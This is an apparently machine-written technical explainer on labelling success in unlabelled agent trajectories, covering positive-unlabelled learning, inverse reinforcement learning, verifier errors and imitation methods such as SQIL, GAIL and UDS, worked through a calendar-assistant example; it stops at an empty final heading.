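# Assigning reward to unlabelled agent trajectories and defining task success in reinforcement learning

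## What it means for an attempt to have no success label

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever led to more reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Most jobs that people now give to software agents or robot arms have no automatic reward, so a developer can end up with thousands of recorded attempts and no record of which ones worked. Often the developer also has demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the job correctly. How much these reveal about the other attempts depends on whether they show every acceptable way of doing the job or only some.

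Suppose an office assistant program has to move a meeting to Thursday. In every demonstration, a person drags the calendar entry to the Thursday column (route A). The program has made 100 attempts of its own. In 20 of them, it correctly follows route A. In another 20, it opens the meeting's details and types the new date into a form (route B), which works just as well but appears in no demonstration. The remaining 60 (group C) fail because the program moves the wrong meeting, chooses the wrong week, or fills in the form without saving it. The developer has recordings of all 100 attempts but does not know which attempts belong to which group.

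### How reward trains a policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, and its policy (its rule for choosing actions) picks an action. For the calendar assistant, the observation is a screenshot and the action is a click, a drag or a keystroke. Success also depends on parts of the state that the screen doesn't show, such as whether the calendar server has stored the change. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. For agents that operate computers, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the instruction followed by a sequence of steps, each containing a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action.

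Rewards can arrive at any step, and the return of a trajectory is their sum, usually with a discount on the later ones. Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences is a simple case: as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lays out, the model gives one response, gets one score, and the episode ends. An agent takes many steps, so designers have a choice. They can reward the result (an outcome reward), or how well the agent carried out the steps (a process reward), or both. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, use a single outcome reward Y(τ), which is 1 if trajectory τ solves the task and 0 if it does not. Training then looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise

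J(θ) = E[Y(τ)],

where the average runs over tasks and over the trajectories that the policy produces on them. Because Y is only ever 0 or 1, its average is a success rate, and raising expected reward is the same thing as succeeding more often. That holds only as long as Y is correct.

One common way to increase J is to follow its gradient. Murphy's derivation arrives at

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

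where R(τ) is the return and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. The sum points in the direction that would make the recorded actions more probable, and the return determines how far to move that way. The environment's own workings drop out of the formula, since they do not depend on θ, so the trainer need not know how the calendar software is built. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, runs an attempt, computes the product and takes a small step.

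With rewards of 0 and 1, a failure would leave the policy unchanged. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average return. If 40 attempts in 100 succeed, each success then counts for +0.6 and each failure for −0.4, and the policy moves towards the successes and away from the failures. A successful attempt wrongly scored 0 can therefore push the policy away from something that worked. Ji and colleagues point out that recent algorithms often compare attempts within a group at the same task, and that they learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

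### Why the label is missing

Human labelling is slow. To build a benchmark for automatic judges of computer-use trajectories, Sun and colleagues had three annotators read each trajectory in full and two senior reviewers settle disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled trajectories, 43% of them successes. This is about 47 minutes for each trajectory in the final set, while training and evaluation can require millions of verdicts. Finer labels take even more work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, required marking where each error began and how it spread. With 1,794 trajectories and more than 63,000 steps, the researchers judged purely manual annotation too expensive, so they had a language model draft the labels for two people to check and finalise. Human ratings also cover only a fraction of the situations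 a robot can get into, and a reward model trained on them may be badly wrong about the rest (Xu and Denil, *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, 2019).

A checking program takes little compute to run, but somebody has to write one by hand for each task, and it needs a live environment to inspect. Sun and colleagues note that stored trajectories no longer have that environment. If the test account behind the 100 calendar recordings is gone, no program can open it to check where the meeting ended up.

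Sometimes checking whether an attempt succeeded would itself do damage. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of issuing a refund and placing an order on a production system, which nobody should do merely to grade an agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to avoid such damage when they ran agents on 144 live websites for *ClawBench*. For each of 153 tasks, a person first completed the workflow and identified the final web request that would commit the purchase or booking. When an agent later sent that request, a browser extension captured its contents and blocked it. No order was created, so the verdict had to rest on the recording and the captured request. The researchers also had to leave out tasks whose side effects they could not contain by blocking one request.

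The recordings may also come from other sources. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) lists human remote control, scripted programs and other agents on the same robot, and allows for some of the data to show a different task. Success depends on both the trajectory and the instruction, so a recording of the assistant cancelling Tuesday's meeting may be a perfect success at cancelling and still have no label for whether it counts as moving the meeting to Thursday.

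In all these cases, a missing label reflects how the records were kept. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys classifiers that learn from labelled positives and an unlabelled remainder. It explains that an unlabelled example may be either a true negative or a positive that nobody picked out. In its medical example, a patient's file lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. If a disease isn't listed, the patient may not have it, or doctors may not have noticed it.

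### The success set and three readings of the demonstrations

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, supply a definition that makes the rest easier to state. For a question x they write the set of correct answers as

σ(x) = { y : r(x, y) = 1 },

where r is a true reward that the learner never observes. A demonstrator who is always right picks answers from inside σ(x), but need not pick from all of it. The set can be enormous: a competition problem in mathematics has countless complete proofs once one counts differences of approach and wording, and any single one of them earns the medal. Put a whole trajectory in the place of y and σ(x) becomes the success set of a task, meaning every trajectory that would accomplish it, whether or not anyone has shown it. The demonstrations are a subset. For the calendar task the success set contains routes A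 and B and presumably others, a keyboard shortcut for instance, and the demonstrations cover route A alone.

Which runs count as successes is partly a decision. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct. A grader who cares only about the answer would count more of the same runs as successes.

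The subset relation does not specify how the demonstrations came to be included, and people who use them have interpreted them in three ways. The strictest interpretation treats them as a complete list of acceptable solutions. An attempt that resembles none of them is a failure, so all 20 form-fillers in the calendar example get 0. Bekker and Davis call the general version, in which everything without a positive label is negative, naive. In work on databases of facts, it is called the "closed-world assumption". They say that it obviously does not hold, but that people often use it because it lets them apply ordinary classification methods. Methods that count every unlabelled attempt as a failure also mark down the 20 correct drags in the calendar example. Some benchmarks are similarly strict about the route an agent takes. Zhang and colleagues list Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks,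 as one that scores an agent by matching its sequence of actions against the recorded one.

A more permissive reading is that the demonstrations are a random sample from the success set. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random", meaning that every success has the same chance of receiving a label, whatever it looks like. Żołna and colleagues constructed such a sample for four simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They gave each success a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, then discarded the reward records. Under this reading, an unfamiliar attempt may be a success that was not sampled, which is why methods that treat unlabelled attempts as a mixture of successes and failures often adopt it.

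If the demonstrations are a random sample of successes and all show route A, then the more of them there are, the rarer route B is likely to be among successes. If half of all successes went by route B, three random demonstrations would all show route A one time in eight, and ten would do so about one time in a thousand. With enough demonstrations, the random-sample reading is therefore close to the complete-list reading, because it implies that route B is either rare among successes or not a success at all.

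That conclusion depends on the sampling, and people who record demonstrations are seldom a random sample. They drag the calendar entry because they are using a mouse. Bekker and Davis handle this case with a propensity score, the probability that a success with given features gets a label. In the calendar example, the score is above zero for route A and zero for route B, so route B's absence from the demonstrations is no evidence of whether it works.

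The last reading treats a demonstration as an illustration of a goal, so what matters is where the person ended up. Zhang and colleagues score their agents this way. They take the target end state and the correct field values from the human run, and an agent may follow a different path if it reaches an equivalent end state. Route B passes because the meeting is on Thursday. An attempt that drags the entry to Wednesday fails, however closely it resembles the demonstrations. The difficulty is deciding which end states are equivalent. Every demonstration may also end with the month view open and the other attendees notified, and somebody has to decide which of these belongs to the goal. Methods that learn to recognise success from examples of the end result require the same decision.

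Choosing among the three readings requires knowing how people made the demonstrations and what they wanted done, because a folder of recorded drags looks the same under all three.

### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A verifier is any program or model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded. A false positive is a failed trajectory that the verifier labels a success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives an example from AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of trajectories with human labels. The task was to find the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot. The agent opened a listing with a phone screenshot, and the run passed. A false negative is a successful trajectory that the verifier labels a failure. For example, any check that requires dragging would fail route B.

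Three ratios summarise these errors. The class prior η is the share of successes among the unlabelled trajectories, here 40 in 100, or 0.4. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded. Recall is the share of successes that the verifier accepts. To see how precision and recall vary between verifiers, suppose that in ten of the 60 failures the agent typed the right date into the form but never saved it, and that three verifiers judge the same 100 attempts.

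| Verifier | Successes accepted | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts route A only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accepts any attempt with the right date on screen | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The precision of the verifier that accepts everything equals the class prior, so a precision figure means little until one knows η.

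A judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is a poor substitute for precision and recall, especially when successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues compared their automatic judge with a human reviewer on 153 runs by the model GPT-5.4. The judge passed 6.54% of the runs, the human passed 8.50%, and the two agreed on 84.97%. These percentages correspond to 10 passes, 13 passes and 23 disagreements, which is possible only if the judge and the human never passed the same run. Either the judge's precision and recall on this model were both zero, or one of the published figures is wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded far more often, the same arithmetic gives a precision of about 0.92 and a recall of about 0.89.

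Which error is worse depends on the use. Quinn and colleagues argue that false positives are worse, because a false positive certifies a broken agent while a false negative only requires a retry. That is reasonable when false negatives are sporadic, but less convincing for the verifier that accepts only route A, because it will reject every retry by route B.

The demonstrations won't reveal the fault either. Bekker and Davis show that if the labelled successes are a random sample of all successes, one can estimate the verifier's recall without further labels by taking the share of them it accepts. But every demonstration in the calendar example is a drag, so the sample isn't random, and the estimate is 1 when the true recall is 0.5.

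## What demonstrations reveal about the solutions nobody showed

At least two reward functions fit the calendar demonstrations perfectly. The drag-only reward gives 1 to an attempt that drags the right meeting to Thursday and 0 to everything else. The either-route reward also gives 1 to an attempt that types the new date into the form and saves it. Any number of additional recorded drags would fit both equally well, but one recording of a person correctly using the form would rule out the drag-only reward. Correct examples can prove that the set of successful attempts is larger than someone assumed, but not that it is smaller.

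### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and works back to a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a key difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind this for an environment with finitely many states. Let R list the reward for arriving in each state, and let γ, a number below 1, be the discount on later rewards. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and P_π the same table under the observed policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

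(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality requires that taking action a for one step and then following π never does better than following π throughout. Each of these conditions is linear in R, so together they define a region of reward functions. The region always contains R = 0, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward.

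Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an agent should do. Ambiguity causes trouble when two rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent might be rewarded only at x, or it might also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path, and its moves would be the same in both cases. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that, in general, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

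Later work often keeps the whole region instead of choosing one point in it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how accurately one can estimate this "feasible reward set", and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the set of all objectives the expert may be optimising. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) calls recovering the set from stored recordings unrealistic unless the data cover every action in every situation. Demonstrations by people who always drag do not provide that coverage.

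Anyone who needs a single reward has to break the tie, and two of the proposed methods count against undemonstrated routes. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from others. In the calendar example, the drag-only reward puts a gap of 1 between dragging and filling in the form, while the either-route reward puts no gap between them, so this rule picks drag-only. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, which would have the same effect. Without such rules, a solver may return a useless constant reward, but they reject the undemonstrated route even though the demonstrations contain no evidence against it.

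### Answering well without knowing the reward

A program that only has to perform a task can do it well without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm that may never recover this unknown reward, but whose policy scores close to the expert's level on it. Joshi and colleagues ask how far this holds when a question has many correct answers.

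Their setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A question x arrives, the learner gives one answer y, and the hidden true reward r⋆(x, y) determines how good it is. A whole proof or program counts as one action. The learner has m training pairs, each a question with an answer from the demonstrator, whose policy is written π̃. The value V(π) of a policy is its average true reward on new questions, and the aim is a learned policy π̂ with

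V(π̂) ≥ V(π̃) − ε.

No learner can achieve this without some assumption that links old questions to new ones. The common choice is to assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class Π, which restricts how the demonstrator picks among correct answers, down to their wording. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that r⋆ belongs to a known class R of candidate reward functions, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They show that this is the weaker assumption if the demonstrator is always right. A small class of demonstrators always yields a class of rewards that is no larger, whereas even one reward function with two correct answers per question allows infinitely many demonstrators.

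The smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Under r₀, the only correct answer to every question is 0, while under r₀₁ both answers are always correct. If r₀ is the true reward, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both candidates.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Suppose it can pick any policy that gives only correct answers under one candidate or the other. The policy it picks reproduces the 0s on questions from the training set. On new questions, a policy that answers 1 scores as well as one that answers 0, because r₀₁ permits both. If nearly all test questions are new, a maximum-likelihood policy can be wrong nearly all the time, and Joshi and colleagues prove that no sample size prevents this. A real network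 would probably still answer 0, since its answers to similar questions tend to go together, but this tendency comes from the network's design, and the theorem shows that maximizing likelihood is not enough to produce it.

One fix is to allow only one policy per candidate reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that reward counts as correct. This works in the two-answer example because the r₀ policy gives each demonstrated 0 a probability of 1, while the r₀₁ policy gives it only 1/2. But it can fail when the demonstrator favours some correct answers over others. Suppose one candidate accepts 101 answers and the other accepts 100, with a single answer on both lists, and the demonstrator always gives that one. Maximum likelihood selects the shorter list, since 1/100 is more than 1/101. If the longer list is the true one, the resulting policy is right one time in a hundred. Joshi and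 colleagues prove that such failures can bring the success rate arbitrarily close to zero.

For the calendar, the same repair would favour the drag-only reward. But the repair assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample, which is false when people drag because they are using a mouse.

### A learner that needs few demonstrations

Joshi and colleagues' own learner keeps a weight for every candidate reward function, starting at 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the candidates that count each answer as correct, and gives the answer with the largest total. It then receives a correct demonstration and updates the weights, but is never told whether its own answer was correct.

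| What the candidate reward counts as correct | New weight |
|---|---|
| Not the demonstrated answer | 0 |
| Both the demonstrated answer and the learner's answer | Unchanged |
| The demonstrated answer but not the learner's answer | Doubled |

The proof that this works is short. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. So the candidates that accept only the learner's answer, which drop to 0, weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated answer, which double. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value |R|, the number of candidates. The true reward function never drops to 0, because the demonstrations are correct, and its weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed the total, so

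M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers. A plain majority vote among the candidates that fit the data so far can make nearly half a million mistakes. In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, answer 0 has weight 2 and answer 1 has weight 1, so the learner always answers 0 and is always right.

The learner turns this into a policy for new questions by running once through the training pairs, keeping the policy it had at each point, and answering each new question with one of these policies chosen at random. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the best possible value grows in proportion to log|R|/ε. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the aim is to come within ε of the demonstrator's value, and the general guarantee needs a number proportional to log|R|/ε², so halving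 ε quadruples the data needed instead of doubling it. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) recovers the faster rate for arbitrary demonstrators when the learner may offer two or more responses. In practice, this requires a verifier to pick the good response.

These guarantees require that the class R is finite and contains the true reward, and that training questions are drawn independently from the same source as the test questions. The results extend to tasks with many steps only if the environment is deterministic, so that the same actions always have the same effect and a whole sequence of actions can count as one answer. That may hold for a test calendar, but not for a live shop whose stock changes between runs. Computation is also an obstacle. A reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^(32N) settings. The logarithm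 of that number is manageable, but a direct implementation needs a separate weight for every setting. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

### Why labelling other agents' attempts is harder

Suppose this learner faces the calendar task, with the drag-only and either-route rewards as its two candidates, each with a weight of 1. Both candidates accept dragging, for a total weight of 2, but only the either-route reward accepts the form (route B), for a weight of 1, so the learner drags. The demonstration is also a drag, so neither weight changes. After a thousand such demonstrations, both weights are still 1. The learner has made no mistakes under either reward and has never had to decide whether route B is correct.

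Now the developer wants labels for the 100 recorded attempts.

| Attempts | Number | Label under drag-only | Label under either-route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drags | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct form entries | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant succeeds 20% of the time under one candidate and 40% under the other. The labeller cannot avoid choosing between them by sticking to drags, because the form entries already exist.

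Even if the learner's weights had moved, they would be a poor guide here, because they do not measure how plausible a candidate reward is. A candidate's weight rises when the learner has been doing badly under it, which protects the learner against whichever reward turns out to be true. Joshi and colleagues stress that the intermediate rewards in methods of this kind are not the true reward, and need not even explain the demonstrator's behaviour. They also convert a class of demonstrators into a class of rewards, using an artificial reward that gives 1 to any answer the demonstrator might give and 0 to all others. If the demonstrator is always right, a policy that scores well on this reward also scores well on the true one, so it is a safe substitute for the learner. But when used to label other agents' work, it is the drag-only reward and fails every correct form entry.

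A cautious developer could label only the attempts on which all the remaining candidates agree. With two candidates, that gives 20 successes and 60 failures, and leaves the 20 form entries out of training. However, a reward that gives 1 to every attempt also fits every correct demonstration. If the class includes that third candidate, the candidates also disagree about the 60 failures, so the developer can label only the correct drags, though the learner would still complete the task correctly by dragging.

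The data needed to learn a verifier reflect this difference. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that one can learn a good checker of step-by-step proofs from about (1/ε)(log|H| + log(1/δ)) training problems, where |H| is the number of candidate checkers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula closely resembles Joshi and colleagues' result for a perfect demonstrator, but here each training problem comes with all of its gold-standard proofs, which is reasonable only when there are few of them. In the calendar example, this would mean having recordings of every acceptable route.

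*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners who see the whole set of correct answers, a single correct answer, or only whether an answer they propose is correct. When the learner sees single correct answers, learning depends on the intersections of small numbers of candidate sets. This fits the calendar case, where dragging is a safe answer because it lies in both candidate success sets. The label for a form entry depends on what lies outside their intersection.

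### Demonstrations that are only acceptable

The demonstrations discussed so far have been correct, or close to the best possible. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people facing a hard task often settle for a good enough result. For example, a novice may be content to land a simulated lunar module without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. The paper defines a trajectory as acceptable if its cost stays below certain thresholds, which may differ between demonstrations and are never shown to the learner.

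Their method avoids having to estimate the thresholds. If an attempt does at least as well as an acceptable demonstration on every feature that contributes to cost, it must be acceptable too. For the lander, the features include distance from the pad and speed of rotation. The training signal, which they call subdominance, measures how far an attempt ξ is from beating a demonstration ξ̃ by a margin on feature k:

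max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1).

Here f_k is the value of feature k, where lower is better, and α_k sets the size of the margin. Reinforcement learning then reduces the total over features and demonstrations. When a demonstration's part of that total reaches zero, the attempt is guaranteed to be acceptable to whoever gave the demonstration, as long as cost never falls when a feature gets worse.

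An attempt can pass this test without resembling the demonstration, so the test allows more new solutions than copying does. An attempt that does worse on one feature loses the guarantee but may still be fine. Shah and colleagues report an example from cartpole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. T-REX, an earlier method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations, kept the pole up almost perfectly, with an average return of 199 against 116 for the held-out demonstrations. It also moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did, so it earned the guarantee only 0.04 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration, though whether it succeeded depends on whether the sideways motion matters.

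The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of features. With 100 synthetic demonstrations per task, the new method mostly matched or beat its rivals on return, though a version of T-REX did far better on a simulated hopping robot. On lunar landings recorded from human players, who averaged 173, the main version reached 193 and every rival averaged below zero. A variant that learned its own features from demonstrations sorted into acceptable and not acceptable averaged −487 on the same landings.

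In the calendar example, suppose the features are the number of actions and the gap between the date on screen and Thursday. A form entry that takes five clicks uses more actions than a single drag, so the method cannot confirm that the form entry succeeded. If the developer drops the number of actions as a feature, the 20 correct form entries qualify, but so do the ten attempts that show the right date but never saved it.

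### What would settle the question

More varied demonstrators are the most direct way to narrow down the possible rewards. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator a declared bound on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their bound. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions nobody had shown before and has a tight enough bound. No demonstrator needs to be an expert overall. In one test, on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the error of the recovered reward from 0.389 to 0.043, while a standard method that pools all the demonstrations improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

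In the calendar example, demonstrations from one colleague who prefers the form would eliminate the drag-only reward. This works only if the declared bound is true. If the developer records her as always succeeding but she sometimes forgets to save, the method may discard the correct reward and keep one that accepts unsaved forms.

Good demonstrations, however varied, can't rule out a reward that accepts everything. That takes labelled failures, which Kim and colleagues note can reduce ambiguity in the reward. The choice of failures matters a great deal. Labelling a drag to Wednesday as a failure rules out the reward that accepts everything, but it doesn't distinguish the drag-only reward from the either-route reward, because both already give it 0. An unsaved form entry is more relevant to route B but riskier to use. If the reward model sees only screenshots in which saved and unsaved forms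 look alike, it may learn from that label that using the form is a failure.

Another option is to watch the same person in different conditions. In Amin and Singh's maze, moving the walls shows whether the agent will take a longer route to reach square y. Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the number of experiments needed to recover the reward, up to its units, grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. A developer could ask the office workers to move a meeting on a phone app that doesn't support dragging. If they use the form and regard the job as done, route B works. If they settled for the form only because the app offered nothing better, the recording reveals less.

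Stating the goal may take less work than any of these. "The meeting must be on Thursday, by whatever route" rules out the drag-only reward before anyone collects data. But a stated goal resolves only the ambiguities its author thought of, and this one doesn't specify whether the other attendees should receive a notice.

The developer can also ask a person, and the form of the question matters. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier methods that request further demonstrations in chosen situations, mainly to learn what the expert does there. Someone who always drags will respond with another drag. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even when the human actively helps the agent learn the reward, some ambiguity remains within a single task. Asking whether a particular attempt counts is more direct. If the developer shows a saved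 form entry to the person who wanted the meeting moved, one yes or no answer is enough to choose between the two candidate rewards. To apply that answer to the other 19 correct form entries, the developer still has to tell them apart from the ten that were never saved.

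## Counting every unlabelled attempt as a failure

A developer with nobody to ask for the missing labels can still fill them in by giving every demonstration a reward of 1 and everything else 0. This rule depends only on where a recording came from, so it labels all 40 of the calendar assistant's successes as failures, whether the assistant used drag (route A) or the form (route B). Three methods published between 2016 and 2022 work well despite such errors. In each, the demonstrations compensate for the mislabelled drags, but nothing compensates for the mislabelled form entries.

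### Constant rewards during practice

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) applies the rule to an agent that keeps acting in the environment while it trains. The method modifies Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state as the reward for taking it plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Q-learning can train on stored steps from any source. SQIL stores every demonstration step with a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes with a reward of 0, and draws half of each training batch from each group.

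An action with a reward of 0 can still acquire a high value if it leads to a state that the demonstrations cover, so the agent learns to return to those states after a mistake. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action, does not teach this recovery. Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with behavioural cloning on a car-racing game in which the car started sideways, a position that no demonstration contained. Cloning scored −45 and SQIL scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert. From the usual starting position, both methods scored about 700.

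SQIL depended on the agent's own steps, which it labelled with zero reward. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting point, it landed successfully 89% of the time, but only 12% when Reddy and colleagues left those steps out of training. The steps show how the lander moves, and that information is correct whatever their reward.

Counting every unlabelled attempt as a failure becomes a problem as the agent improves, because more of its stored steps match the expert's but still get a reward of 0. This lowers the average reward for expert-like behaviour. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps that average at or above 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the agent's own steps, or 0.5 with the default λ = 1. Reddy and colleagues found that this decline did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

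### A discriminator that separates expert from agent

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the constant rewards with the output of a classifier. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a network called the discriminator, whose output D(s, a) estimates the probability that the agent, rather than the expert, took action a in state s. Its training maximises

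E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The policy then gets a reward of −log D(s, a), which is large for steps that look like the expert's. The agent makes new attempts, the discriminator adjusts to them, the policy adjusts to the discriminator, and the cycle repeats. For any given policy, the discriminator that maximises the expression above is

D(s, a) = ρ_agent(s, a) / (ρ_agent(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a)),

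where ρ is how often each of them takes that action in that state.

In the calendar assistant example, we can treat each attempt as a single action. The people always drag, and the assistant drags correctly in 20% of its attempts, so D for a correct drag is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, and the reward is log 6, about 1.79. Form entries and failures appear only among the assistant's attempts, so for both, D is 1 and the reward is 0. An assistant that always used the form and never failed would therefore get 0 on every attempt.

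As the assistant shifts towards dragging, D for a correct drag rises to 1/2 and the reward falls to about 0.69. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes this end point, where the discriminator outputs 0.5 in all cases. The discriminator can then no longer serve as a verifier, because its output doesn't depend on what happened.

The discriminator is still trained to separate the assistant's drags from people's, because its labels record who acted, not whether the action worked. Every correct drag by the assistant is labelled "agent". If the assistant's drags are identical to people's, the discriminator can do no better than 0.5. But if they differ in any visible way, it can improve its score by using the difference, even if it has nothing to do with the task. For example, if the assistant moves the pointer in perfectly straight lines, the discriminator could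 use that to identify every successful drag as the agent's. Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled reward learning corrects for this by allowing for successes among the agent's attempts.

Ho and Ermon recognised a related problem, which is that a policy that exactly matched a finite set of demonstrations could never take a step missing from them. Their method, GAIL, penalises the overall difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its neural network generalises to similar steps. This lets it tolerate a drag that starts a few pixels further left, but doesn't help with a form entry, which looks nothing like a drag.

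This tolerance was enough for GAIL to perform well on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at making a simulated humanoid walk, where cloning never passed 60%. These scores measure how well the agent performs, so an agent that learns one good route scores as well as one that learns several.

### Zero reward for stored recordings

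SQIL and GAIL both need an agent that can keep making attempts. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, which is the calendar developer's position. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small set D_L of steps with true rewards and a large set D_U without any. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled step the lowest reward possible in the task, which they set to 0. The effective dataset is

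D_eff = D_L ∪ {(s, a, s′, 0) : (s, a, s′) ∈ D_U},

where s′ is the state that followed. If f(s, a) is the share of recordings of a given step that have a true reward, the average reward for that step in the combined data is f(s, a) · r(s, a).

Suppose the calendar developer has 20 demonstrations, all of route A, and adds the 100 unlabelled attempts.

| Attempts | Labelled 1 | Set to 0 | Average label | True reward |
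|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drags (A) | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct form entries (B) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures (C) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the reward for dragging does no harm by itself, because dragging still has the highest average reward, so a policy trained on these labels will drag. Even with 980 unlabelled drags, the average would be 0.02, which is still above 0 but easier to lose in noise. The form entries have the same label as the failures, so collecting more of either won't separate them.

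Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the resulting policy π performs. Let π_β be the mixture of behaviour that produced the combined recordings, and J the true expected return. With high probability, and provided that the data contain every action in every state,

J(π) ≥ J(π_β) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

The reward bias is the cost of the wrong labels:

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ [d_β(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a),

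where d_β and d_π are how often the recordings and the new policy include each step, and γ is the discount. It equals the improvement that the labels show minus the improvement that really occurs. In the calendar example, which has a single decision and so no discounting, the 120 recordings have an average label of 1/6 and a true success rate of 1/2. A policy that always drags scores 1/2 by the labels and 1 in truth. The labels show a gain of 1/3 where the real gain is 1/2, so the bias is −1/6. Because the bound subtracts it, the wrong labels raise the guarantee in this case.

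Sampling error comes from having too few recordings. It grows as the policy departs from recorded behaviour, and shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings of each state. The policy-improvement term is the gain that offline training is guaranteed to produce on the effective dataset, and equals (α/(1 − γ)) D(π, π_β). Here D measures the distance between the new policy and the recorded behaviour, and α sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. Adding unlabelled data reduces sampling error and can increase the improvement, but may also increase reward bias.

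### Three conditions that favour zero labels

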